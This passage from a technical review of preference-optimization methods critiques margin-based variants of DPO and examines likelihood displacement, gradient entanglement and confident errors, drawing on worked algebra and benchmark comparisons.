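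This substitution would be fair on average for text sampled from the reference. But preference training raises the probability of one observed response and lowers that of the other, so the error has a consistent direction. In the two-token example for TDPO's gradient, M is 1.504 and δ is 0.203. The substitute for the preferred response's KL is log(0.25/0.36) = −0.365, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

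A simpler objection is that M equals d, so if δ also equaled M, d − δ would be zero for every pair. The TDPO1 loss would stay at log 2, and TDPO1 could not learn anything. The appendix also has a sign problem. Wu and colleagues approximate the sequential KL there by log(π/ref), the negative of the correct expression in the main text. This gives −M, which they then rewrite as M.

Even if AlphaDPO's offset matched δ accurately, it would not reproduce TDPO's restraint, because that restraint comes from the gradient of δ and AlphaDPO stops the gradient of its offset.

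### AlphaDPO's experiments

The theory is weak, but the method may still work. Wu and colleagues trained four chat models on the same data used for SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates not corrected for length on Arena-Hard.

| Model | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | AlphaDPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | SimPO, Arena-Hard (%) | AlphaDPO, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
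| Llama 3 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Mistral | 30.2 | 32.3 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3 v0.2 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 57.8 | 60.8 |

The average gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 2.25 points, not the 3 given in the text, and uncorrected win rates rose by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. No single gain is large compared with the noise in such scores, but all are positive, and they remain at 1.5 to 2 points when both methods drop length normalisation. Tuning may account for part of the difference, since SimPO's listed search range for beta is 2 to 8, while AlphaDPO used a beta of 10 on Llama 3 v0.2 and Gemma 2.

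Wu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the offset. These are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Llama 3 v0.2 (%) | Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| α = 0 (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| γ = 0 | 51.2 | 31.9 |
| M not normalised | 56.5 | 32.1 |
| No stop-gradient | 2.7 | 27.2 |
| Policy only: U × π^α | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Reference only: U × ref^α | 56.3 | 28.6 |
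| Inverse reference: U × (1/ref)^α | 56.3 | 32.2 |

On Llama 3 v0.2, removing the constant γ lowers the score by 7.5 points, while removing the adaptive part, controlled by α, lowers it by 3.1. On Mistral, removing γ lowers the score by only 0.4 points. Meng and colleagues similarly found that SimPO's margin gave little benefit on their Mistral-Instruct model.

The last two rows test the sign of the reference term. U × ref^α subtracts the reference's log ratio, as DPO does, and U × (1/ref)^α adds it, as AlphaDPO does. On Llama, both signs have the same score. On Mistral, DPO's sign scores below SimPO, while the reversed sign recovers nearly all of AlphaDPO's gain without using the policy. This fits the algebra above and suggests a fixed margin, computed once before training, might do about as well on some models.

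The formula also plausibly explains the collapse to 2.7% without the stop-gradient. Once training can change M*, it can lower the loss by shrinking the policy's lead on a pair. If both responses have n tokens and the mean and standard deviation of M are treated as fixed, raising the preferred response's log-probability by one unit raises u by beta/n and the margin by α × beta divided by the standard deviation of M. When that standard deviation is below α × n, the margin grows faster than u, so training lowers the preferred response's log-probability and raises the rejected one's.

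With α = 0.2, beta = 10 and 300 tokens, this happens until the log-ratio gaps vary by about 6 across pairs, which they would not do early in training. The Mistral settings give the same threshold, but Mistral lost only 5 points, so the calculation can't fully explain the results.

To assess drift, Wu and colleagues plotted sequential KL on preferred and rejected responses. As α increased, KL stayed level or fell slightly compared with SimPO. This is reassuring but weak evidence that AlphaDPO controls drift. Its offset averages γ whatever the value of α, and no gradient through the offset pulls the policy toward the reference, so one would expect KL to stay roughly the same. Wu and colleagues also evaluated four checkpoints along each run and found that AlphaDPO's win rate declined only modestly as KL grew.

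Wu and colleagues also compared AlphaDPO with TDPO. After length correction, TDPO scored 52.8%, AlphaDPO with δ in place of M scored 56.9%, and ordinary AlphaDPO scored 58.7%. The table labels the model as the original Llama 3, but the 58.7% matches the result for v0.2. If v0.2 is right, TDPO scored slightly above DPO's 51.9% with length correction and below DPO without it (45.9% against 50.8%). Wu and colleagues conclude that token-level estimates are error-prone when the reference is poor, but the 1.8-point gap between the two versions of AlphaDPO is weak evidence for that. The larger gap between TDPO and AlphaDPO with δ comes from changes unrelated to the choice between δ and M, including length normalisation and γ.

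### Larger margins for pairs the model already separates

γ-PO also favours pairs with a large current gap, but it measures the gap with the same score that the loss trains. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, argue that a small gap marks an ambiguous pair whose label may be wrong, so training should ask less of it. They give pair i the margin

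γᵢ = γ₀ × n × pᵢ,

where n is 256, the number of recent pairs under consideration, and the shares pᵢ add up to one. The average margin is therefore γ₀. At each step a short inner calculation chooses the shares that minimise

average of −log σ(dᵢ − γᵢ) + τ × KL( p ‖ uniform ).

A margin adds most to the loss on pairs with a small gap, so minimizing the loss shifts margin from those pairs to pairs with a large gap, where it adds little. The KL term keeps the margins from spreading too far apart, and τ sets its strength. This term does not limit drift from the reference model.

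How far they spread follows from the derivative. At the minimum,

γᵢ = C × γ₀ × exp( −(γ₀/τ) × σ(γᵢ − dᵢ) ),

with the same C for every pair. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin can exceed the smallest by at most a factor of exp(γ₀/τ). With the listed settings, that is 1.5% on Mistral, 2.5% on Gemma 2, 4% on Llama 3 and 10.5% on Qwen2.5. Differences this small would hardly change training.

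The listed γ₀ may again be a ratio that the code multiplies by beta. The limits would then be 4%, 28%, 49% and a factor of 2.7, and γ-PO would differ substantially from SimPO on every model except Mistral. In either case, pairs with small gaps generally still get more gradient weight than pairs with large gaps, and the margin only narrows the difference.

Sun and colleagues explain the method's robustness by likening it to label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. They derive a formula for ε and say that it is larger for ambiguous pairs. But for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a small amount, the formula gives a negative ε. With a gap of 0.2, γ₀ = 0.4 and a margin reduced to 0.39, ε is about −2%. This happens because they match the values of the two losses, and a lower margin reduces the loss on such a pair while smoothing raises it. Their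 theorem therefore does not support the intuition. The intuition still holds if the gradients are matched instead, which gives a positive ε because a lower margin and a smoothed label both weaken the gradient.

Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 54.3% to 55.4% on Llama 3, from 29.3% to 31.2% on Mistral, from 70.9% to 72.0% on Gemma 2, and from 33.3% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5. Gains on Arena-Hard were larger, between 2.2 and 6.7 percentage points. The headline average improvement of 4.4% is relative, not in percentage points. Training time increased by less than 1%.

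On Mistral, γ-PO's base margin was 0.15, lower than any value in SimPO's search range. Margins in that setting can differ between pairs by only a few percent, so the gain more likely comes from the smaller constant than from the variation. The comparison with DPO has a similar flaw, because γ-PO adds a positive margin to a loss that had none.

Reversing labels at random tests the explanation more directly. On Mistral, γ-PO's average lead over SimPO across the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores was 2.1 points with no labels reversed, 1.4 with 10% reversed, and 1.6 with 20% reversed. If γ-PO helped mainly by discounting wrong labels, its lead should have grown as more labels were reversed.

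### Larger margins for pairs below the average

AMaPO makes the opposite choice. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe existing margins as wasting gradient on pairs the model already ranks correctly and giving too little to pairs it gets wrong. Their method keeps SimPO's reward gap u and computes its mean μ and standard deviation s over the current batch. It then sets

g = max( μ × (μ − u)/s, 0 ).

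A pair below the batch mean has a positive g and a margin of beta × exp(g), which is at least beta. All other pairs have no margin. With μ = 1, s = 1 and beta = 3, the value that worked best in the paper's tests, the weights are as follows.

| Reward gap u | Margin | Gradient weight | Weight with no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
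| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In effect, AMaPO splits each batch in two and gives the lower part nearly full weight. The exponential makes some margins very large, but a weight cannot exceed one, so increasing a margin beyond a certain size has no effect.

AMaPO separates pairs by the batch mean, not by whether the model ranks them correctly. Late in training, a model may rank every pair in a batch correctly with gaps from 2 to 4, and AMaPO will still push the pairs below the mean at close to full strength. When μ is negative, meaning that the model misranks the batch on average, g is positive for pairs above the mean and zero for pairs below it, so the wrong pairs get the margins. This is most likely at the start of training, when the policy has not yet learned the preferences.

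Deng and colleagues tested AMaPO against both SimPO and AlphaDPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | SimPO (%) | AlphaDPO (%) | AMaPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| Mistral Base | 21.5 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 44.7 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| Mistral Instruct | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaDPO outperforms SimPO only on the Instruct models, where its designers had tested it. AMaPO outperforms SimPO on all four models but ties with AlphaDPO on the Instruct models, even though the two methods adjust their margins in nearly opposite directions. This tie makes it hard to credit the theory behind either method about which pairs should get the larger margin.

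The ablations add to the doubt. On Llama 3 Base, every part of AMaPO seems to help, and removing both the exponential and the normalisation lowers the win rate from 26.3% to 20.7%. On Llama 3 Instruct, the same change raises it from 46.1% to 47.2%. Giving a margin to above-average pairs as well, which contradicts the method's central idea, raises it to 48.6%. Deng and colleagues nevertheless call the full combination essential, citing its MT-Bench score of 7.2, compared with 6.7 to 7.0 for the reduced versions.

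AMaPO was designed mainly to improve ranking, and the evidence that it does varies by model. On UltraFeedback pairs with responses from an unfamiliar source, Mistral Base ranked 83.6% of pairs correctly with AMaPO and 76.1% with SimPO. For Mistral Instruct, the figures were 91.7% with AMaPO and 86.3% with SimPO. On the two Llama models, the methods were within a point of each other. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences in quality, AMaPO's average was 0.6 to 1.7 points above SimPO's.

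### A margin from the reference model's probabilities

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy ranks the preferred response first on every pair. A bad reference can prevent that ranking, so they look for a margin that will overcome the reference.

Premature satisfaction shows that a bad reference can do harm, but the claim about equivalence is too strong. To prove that the objectives differ, Yang and colleagues construct a policy with a slightly larger gap than the RLHF optimum and show that its DPO loss is lower. This works only because every label on the pair marks the same response as better, and it would also work with an excellent reference. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a minority marking the worse response as better, DPO's minimum is the RLHF optimum, whichever response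 that optimum favours.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds γ times the average of log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) to the RLHF objective. Solving for the reward as in DPO produces an offset containing 1/π*(y|x), because that is the derivative of log π*(y|x) with respect to the probability. The optimal policy π* is unknown, so they substitute the reference:

m = γ × ( 1/ref(y⁺|x) + 1/ref(y⁻|x) ).

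The margin is always positive and has to be computed only once. It is larger for pairs that the reference finds improbable, which are not necessarily the pairs it misranks. If the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.001, it ranks them correctly, yet the bracket equals 1,100. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the ranking is wrong, but the bracket is only 12.5.

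Taken literally, the formula is also unusable for long responses. If the token probabilities in a 200-token response have a geometric mean of 0.5, the response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. With γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, two such responses give a margin near 10⁶⁰. Every pair would have a gradient weight of one throughout training, and changing γ would make no difference. But the length-controlled win rate rose from about 26% at γ = 0.10 and 0.15 to between 31% and 34% at γ from 0.20 to 0.40, so the experiments probably used probabilities normalised for length. In that case, with γ = 0.25, two responses with a geometric mean of 0.5 would have a margin of 1, and no pair could have a margin below 0.5. The method would then be close to DPO with a constant margin, which did not help when Meng and colleagues tried it.

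There is also a guarantee that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy rank every pair correctly. The proof assumes that the margin adds m/beta to the optimal log-ratio gap, which is true for an offset that changes sign with the label. The assumption fails here because this offset always favours the labelled winner.

On a Llama 3 chat model, the method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it was 32.6%, against 30.0% and 28.9%. In a more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs.

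| Share of data used to damage the reference | DPO (%) | Constrained method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

These length-controlled win rates are good evidence that a positive margin helps when the reference is a poor model to stay close to. They do not show that the margin has to depend on the reference's probabilities, since no run used a constant margin.

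Yang and colleagues also derive a version aimed at the misranked pairs. Apart from some smoothing, its margin is beta × max(0, γ − R), where R is again the reference's log ratio and γ is now the smallest log ratio the policy should reach. Subtracting this margin from DPO's reward gap leaves beta × (P − max(R, γ)), where P is the policy's log ratio, so the method amounts to DPO with R raised to γ wherever it is lower. With γ = 0, this is the correction that Yuan and colleagues proposed for premature satisfaction.

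Yang and colleagues did not train a model with this version, but they tested the γ = 0 case as a baseline. It scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while the constrained method scored 34.0% under the same judge. The comparison includes no DPO score from that judge, so it is unclear whether raising the reference's log ratio to zero gave better or worse results than DPO.

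## Why a larger gap does not fix the probability of either response

When the offset m is fixed, a loss on d − m depends on the policy only through d, the difference between two scores, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference gives each of two responses a log-probability of −100, beta is 0.1 and m is 1. Two policies can then have the same loss but assign very different probabilities to the responses.

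| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Reward gap d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −100 | −100 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Policy A | −95 | −115 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Policy B | −130 | −150 | 2 | 0.31 |

Policies A and B have the same gradient weight, 0.27, even though A makes the preferred response 148 times as likely as it was under the reference and B makes it about 10 trillion times less likely.

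Under the optimal policy, a response becomes more likely than under the reference only if its reward exceeds beta × log Z(x), where Z(x) is the partition function. The DPO derivation cancels Z(x) by comparing two responses, so the loss does not indicate whether either probability should rise or fall. A fall in both probabilities can be correct, because the optimal policy makes both responses less likely if they are worse than what the reference usually writes. But the DPO loss does not distinguish this case from one where the preferred response is the best available answer and should become more likely.

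DPO training can produce a policy like B. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks a GPT-2 Medium model trained with DPO on 100 dialogue pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. A thousand epochs is far more than normal, but by epoch 100 the average for the preferred responses had already fallen by 33.

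### Gradient entanglement

DPO's update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, but both pushes act on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the resulting interference gradient entanglement. Write ∇⁺ and ∇⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step of gradient descent,

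- change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C × ( ‖∇⁺‖² − ⟨∇⁺, ∇⁻⟩ )
- change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C × ( ⟨∇⁺, ∇⁻⟩ − ‖∇⁻‖² )

where C is the learning rate times beta times the gradient weight. The inner product ⟨∇⁺, ∇⁻⟩ is large when the parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. The preferred response gains probability only if the inner product is below ‖∇⁺‖², and the rejected one loses probability only if it is below ‖∇⁻‖². The gap widens in any case, because its change is C × ‖∇⁺ − ∇⁻‖², which is never negative.

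For example, let the squared gradient norms be 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one. If the inner product of the gradients is 3, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 6, in units of C. If the inner product is 5, both fall, the preferred response's by 1 and the rejected response's by 4. If the preferred response has the larger norm, both can rise instead, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger norm.

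They tested the condition by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. In one dataset the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative". In others, both responses continued after the label with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred response gained probability only in the single-word case, and it lost more as the shared ending grew longer. At the word that differs, the two responses' gradients oppose each other. At the shared words after it, the model predicts the same token in nearly the same context, so the gradients point the same way, and lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one.

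This experiment changes the data and keeps the loss fixed, so it is good evidence for the mechanism. The responses are artificially similar, though, and real pairs usually differ in more than one word.

### What a larger margin adds

A fixed offset changes only the gradient weight, which is part of C, so at any point in training it cannot change whether the probability of a pair's preferred response rises or falls.

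In the example with an inner product of 5, the preferred response loses 1 unit of log-probability for every 3 units the gap widens. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1 lets the gap widen by another 10 units before the weight fades. If the gradients kept the same proportions, the preferred response would lose a further 3.3 units as the gap widened by those 10 units, making it 28 times less likely. This fits the falling likelihoods that Meng and colleagues saw as they raised SimPO's margin. If the preferred response's probability is rising instead, a larger margin raises it further.

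Across a batch, a constant margin also shifts the update toward pairs the model already separates well. Only an offset with its own gradient, such as TDPO2's KL term for the rejected response, changes the direction of the update for a single pair.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss decreases. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

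Their main experiment tried to make chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request they sampled two answers from the model and labelled a refusal as better than an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of requests. In these pairs, DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, which made refusals in general less likely. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

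Razin and colleagues predict which pairs cause this with a score computed from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. They sum the hidden states along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of preferred responses always fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, while edit distance between the responses predicted little of the drop.

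Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Displacement does not depend on an added margin, since plain DPO has none.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so whatever probability both responses lose goes to other text. In a smaller test, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

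The geometry of word representations can explain why widening the gap between two responses may favor a third. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, one for negation and one for being a plain answer, so that "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, (−1, 1). Each word's logit changes by its inner product with that direction, which is 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "Yes" gains the most because the component shared by the two negative words cancels in the subtraction, leaving a direction that points toward "Yes".

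The result is compatible with the single-word case of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, where the preferred word gained probability. Their theorem for that case assumes that the hidden states are frozen and only the output layer is trained, which rules out this movement. They did not freeze the hidden states in their training run, so the outcome also depends on the words and the model.

A second mechanism, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect, favours text that is already likely. For example, a prefix that only the rejected response reaches might have next-token probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, where the last is for the rejected token. Lowering the rejected token's log-probability raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The likeliest token has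 gained 9 points, although the rejected token started with only 1%, and the two middle tokens have lost almost half their probability, although neither was labelled.

At a prefix that both responses share, these side effects cancel in the logits, so the update directly changes only the logits of the two labelled tokens. Squeezing therefore starts after the responses diverge, and it affects the preferred response through the model's shared parameters.

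In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the redistribution in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's HH dialogues. Their method, Gate-DPO, shrinks the rejected response's term in the loss once that response's tokens become improbable. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training.

| Method | Gap between the responses | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
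|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended fine-tuning | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under plain DPO, the model's own most likely outputs gained 5.85. The last three methods widened the gap by nearly the same amount, yet the preferred responses lost 12 units under one and gained 1 under another. This is direct evidence that the size of the gap does not determine either probability. The drop in the preferred responses also varies by model. With the same data, DPO lowered them by only 0.06 on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

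### SLIME and separate terms for each response

One remedy is to add terms that depend on a single response. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three:

- −0.1 × log π(y⁺|x), which raises the preferred response
- 0.1 × softplus( −log π(t) − 1.25 )^2.5, averaged over the tokens t of the rejected response, where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ)
- max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ( −2.5 × (Δ − 1) ), where Δ is the difference in log-probability between the two responses

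The second term keeps the probabilities of rejected tokens from collapsing. The penalty is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 2.1 for one with a probability of 0.01. The third term contains two margins. The sigmoid reduces its gradient as Δ passes 1, and the gradient is zero once Δ reaches 1.5. The main text defines Δ with total log-probabilities, but the appendix uses averages per token. This matters because an average difference of 1.5 is almost twice the largest margin that Meng and colleagues required in SimPO, while a total difference of 1.5 is tiny.

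Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score of the preference methods on all three. It scored 5.49, 5.93 and 6.15, while DPO scored 4.92, 5.30 and 5.15. On Arena-Hard, SLIME led on two of the models, but DPO led on Llama 3.2, with 11.1 to SLIME's 9.7. Afanasyev and Iov also tested SLIME on Gemma 3 with one part removed at a time.

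| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the preferred-response term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the rejected-response term | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

On MT-Bench, the terms for individual responses matter more than the margins, as the algebra would suggest. The Arena-Hard scores have errors of about ±1 point, so their order is weak evidence. The ablation separates the margins from the other terms, but it removes the margins instead of varying their size.

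The claim that SLIME prevents "unlearning" is weaker, because Afanasyev and Iov infer it from benchmark scores rather than from the probabilities of preferred responses. Part of their case is that SimPO fell to 0.7 on Arena-Hard with Gemma 3, but they used one SimPO setting for all three models, and SimPO is sensitive to tuning.

Keeping the preferred response's probability from falling may not be enough to preserve the model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies length-normalised DPO with a similar extra term. The preferred responses' rewards stayed flat, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the preference data.

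### Suppressing the loser while preserving the winner

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, leave the loss as it is and rebalance its gradient. Any loss on the two log-probabilities moves the model along w⁺ × ∇⁺ − w⁻ × ∇⁻, where w⁺ and w⁻ are its weights on the two responses. If the gradients have a positive cosine similarity ρ, the preferred response holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls when

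ρ × ‖∇⁻‖/‖∇⁺‖ ≤ w⁺/w⁻ ≤ ‖∇⁻‖/( ρ × ‖∇⁺‖ ).

This range is called the disentanglement band. In the earlier example with an inner product of 5, ρ is 0.83 and the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is outside this band, so both responses become less likely. A constant margin multiplies w⁺ and w⁻ by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.

Their method, reward calibration, sets the ratio to ‖∇⁻‖/‖∇⁺‖, which is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024. In the example the ratio is 1.5, so the preferred response gains 0.8 and the rejected one loses 1.2. With this protection the gap grows more slowly, by 2.0 instead of 3.

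Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of both responses on models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that calibration more often kept the preferred response's log-probability from falling. The benefit for benchmarks is less clear. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, calibration raised DPO's average over four tests from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on a smoothing setting. On Qwen2.5, it raised the average over six tests by only 0.5 points.

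The largest reported gain for DPO, from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral 7B, looks unreliable. The uncalibrated DPO model scored near chance on two multiple-choice tests, yet solved 37.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, as many as the models that trained successfully. Its scores on three tests also match those of another failed run to the last digit. An evaluation or copying error seems at least as likely as a collapse that did not affect mathematics.

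Calibration changes the balance between the two responses' gradients without changing the loss value or any offset. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of that balance and does not test the size of the margin.

### Confident errors and a cap on the gap

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a different harm: wrong answers that a model gives with near certainty. They asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these answers as their base versions. For Mistral 7B, the count rose from 97 to 1,366.

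That comparison covers all of post-training, not only preference training. In a series of public Llama 3.1 checkpoints taken after each stage, the error count was 63 for the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. DPO more than doubled the errors, but supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled them, and reinforcement learning added more without a pairwise loss.

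Huang, Li and colleagues blame the unbounded reward gap. They prove that DPO's gradient never vanishes at a finite gap, and conclude that the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely tokens must grow without limit. That conclusion does not follow, because a policy can widen the reward gap by making a rejected answer ever less likely, which need not separate its two most likely tokens.

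One remedy replaces d in the DPO loss with the smaller of d and a cap. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model's predictions are certain and lower when they are uncertain. When d exceeds the cap, the gradient is zero, whereas a positive margin would increase the gradient. An instruction-tuned Mistral 7B was trained this way on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs.

| Epoch | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy (%) | Capped: confident errors | Capped: accuracy (%) |
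|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6 | 1,591 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8 | 1,559 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9 | 1,480 | 47.6 |

(A second table in the paper gives different error rates for epochs 2 to 5, but agrees on these three.)

This comparison comes closer to isolating the growth of the gap than the tests of SLIME or reward calibration, because the two losses are identical below the cap. It shows that continuing to widen gaps can do harm. However, DPO's gradient weight is already only 0.02 at a gap of 3.8, so the harm took many passes over the same pairs to build up. After one epoch, the usual length of training, the cap removed only 2.4% of the confident errors. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have avoided most of the damage without a new loss.

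## What the comparisons between variants can show

Researchers test these offsets in two main ways. Some train a small model on a task with a known reward and plot that reward against KL from the reference model. Others train a chat model and have another model judge its answers, often without measuring KL at all. The small experiments can separate the effect of an offset from the effect of extra drift from the reference model, but only on simple tasks. Chat benchmarks are closer to real use, but the same method's score can differ between papers by more than the gain reported for a new method.

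### Why equal KL matters

Beta and the offset both affect how far the policy moves, so an effect that seems to come from the offset in a comparison at a single beta can sometimes be reproduced by lowering beta. For the pair on which 80% of labels favour response A, a constant margin of 1 and a beta of 1 give an optimal log-ratio gap of 2.15. Plain DPO has the same optimum at a beta of 0.64, so on this pair alone, adding the margin is equivalent to lowering beta.

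The two losses differ once the data contain other pairs. For a pair with a 60–40 split, the optimal gap is 0.73 with the margin and 0.63 with the smaller beta. In this idealised calculation, a constant margin can improve the reward at a given KL only by spreading the movement differently across pairs.

A reward–KL frontier can detect such a difference because it compares methods at the same KL. Amini and colleagues used 14 values of beta for their film-review frontier, while Zeng and colleagues used one for TDPO, so this kind of evidence is stronger for ODPO. But both studies took their preference labels from a classifier, so the labels contained little of the disagreement that distinguishes a margin from a smaller beta in the calculation above.

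Meng and colleagues (SimPO) and Wu and colleagues (AlphaDPO) measured KL only on the dataset's responses, not on text that the trained models generate.

The table lists the main variants. A dash in the last column means the main evidence for the method is win rates or ranking accuracy.

| Method | Source of the offset | Gradient through the offset? | Reference model? | KL measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
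| R-DPO | Difference in length | No | Yes | Yes |
| TDPO1 | Difference in sequential KL | Yes | Yes | Frontier at one beta |
| TDPO2 | The same difference, scaled by α | On the rejected response only | Yes | Frontier at one beta |
| ODPO | Scores or human ratings | No | Yes | Frontier at 14 betas |
| SimPO | Constant | No | No | On preferred responses |
| RePO (ReLU version) | Constant | No | No | – |
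| DPO-PoP | Reward gap of a weaker preference | No | Yes | – |
| Uncertainty-normalized margin DPO | Strength ratings, with a learned scale per prompt | No | Yes | – |
| AlphaDPO | Constant plus the policy's normalised movement from the reference | No | Yes | On both responses |
| γ-PO added to SimPO | Constant, redistributed by current reward gaps | No | No | – |
| AMaPO | Position of the reward gap within its batch | No | No | – |
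| Constrained preference optimization | Reference model's probabilities | No | Yes | – |

### The same method in different papers

The SimPO and AlphaDPO papers both test a range of methods on Mistral-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | SimPO paper (%) | AlphaDPO paper (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 19.0 | +1.9 |
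| DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 | −6.5 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 21.4 | −5.9 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 19.4 | −5.1 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 22.3 | +2.0 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 | −1.9 |
| AlphaDPO | – | 32.3 | – |

AlphaDPO scores 2.1 points above Wu and colleagues' rerun of SimPO, but only 0.2 above SimPO's original score. Its gain over the untrained model is 13.3 points, less than the 15.0 that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO. DPO's gain falls from 9.7 points in Meng and colleagues' results to 1.3 in Wu and colleagues', where DPO scores below IPO instead of above it.

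Different search ranges probably don't explain the fall in DPO's score, since both papers list the same three values of beta for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and nearly the same learning rates. Wu and colleagues say they reran SimPO because the underlying models had been updated, so its original results no longer applied directly. The higher score before training suggests that the model or its evaluation did change, but it doesn't explain why DPO did worse. The fall also seems specific to Mistral, since DPO's scores on the original Llama 3 setup were 40.3% and 40.2%.

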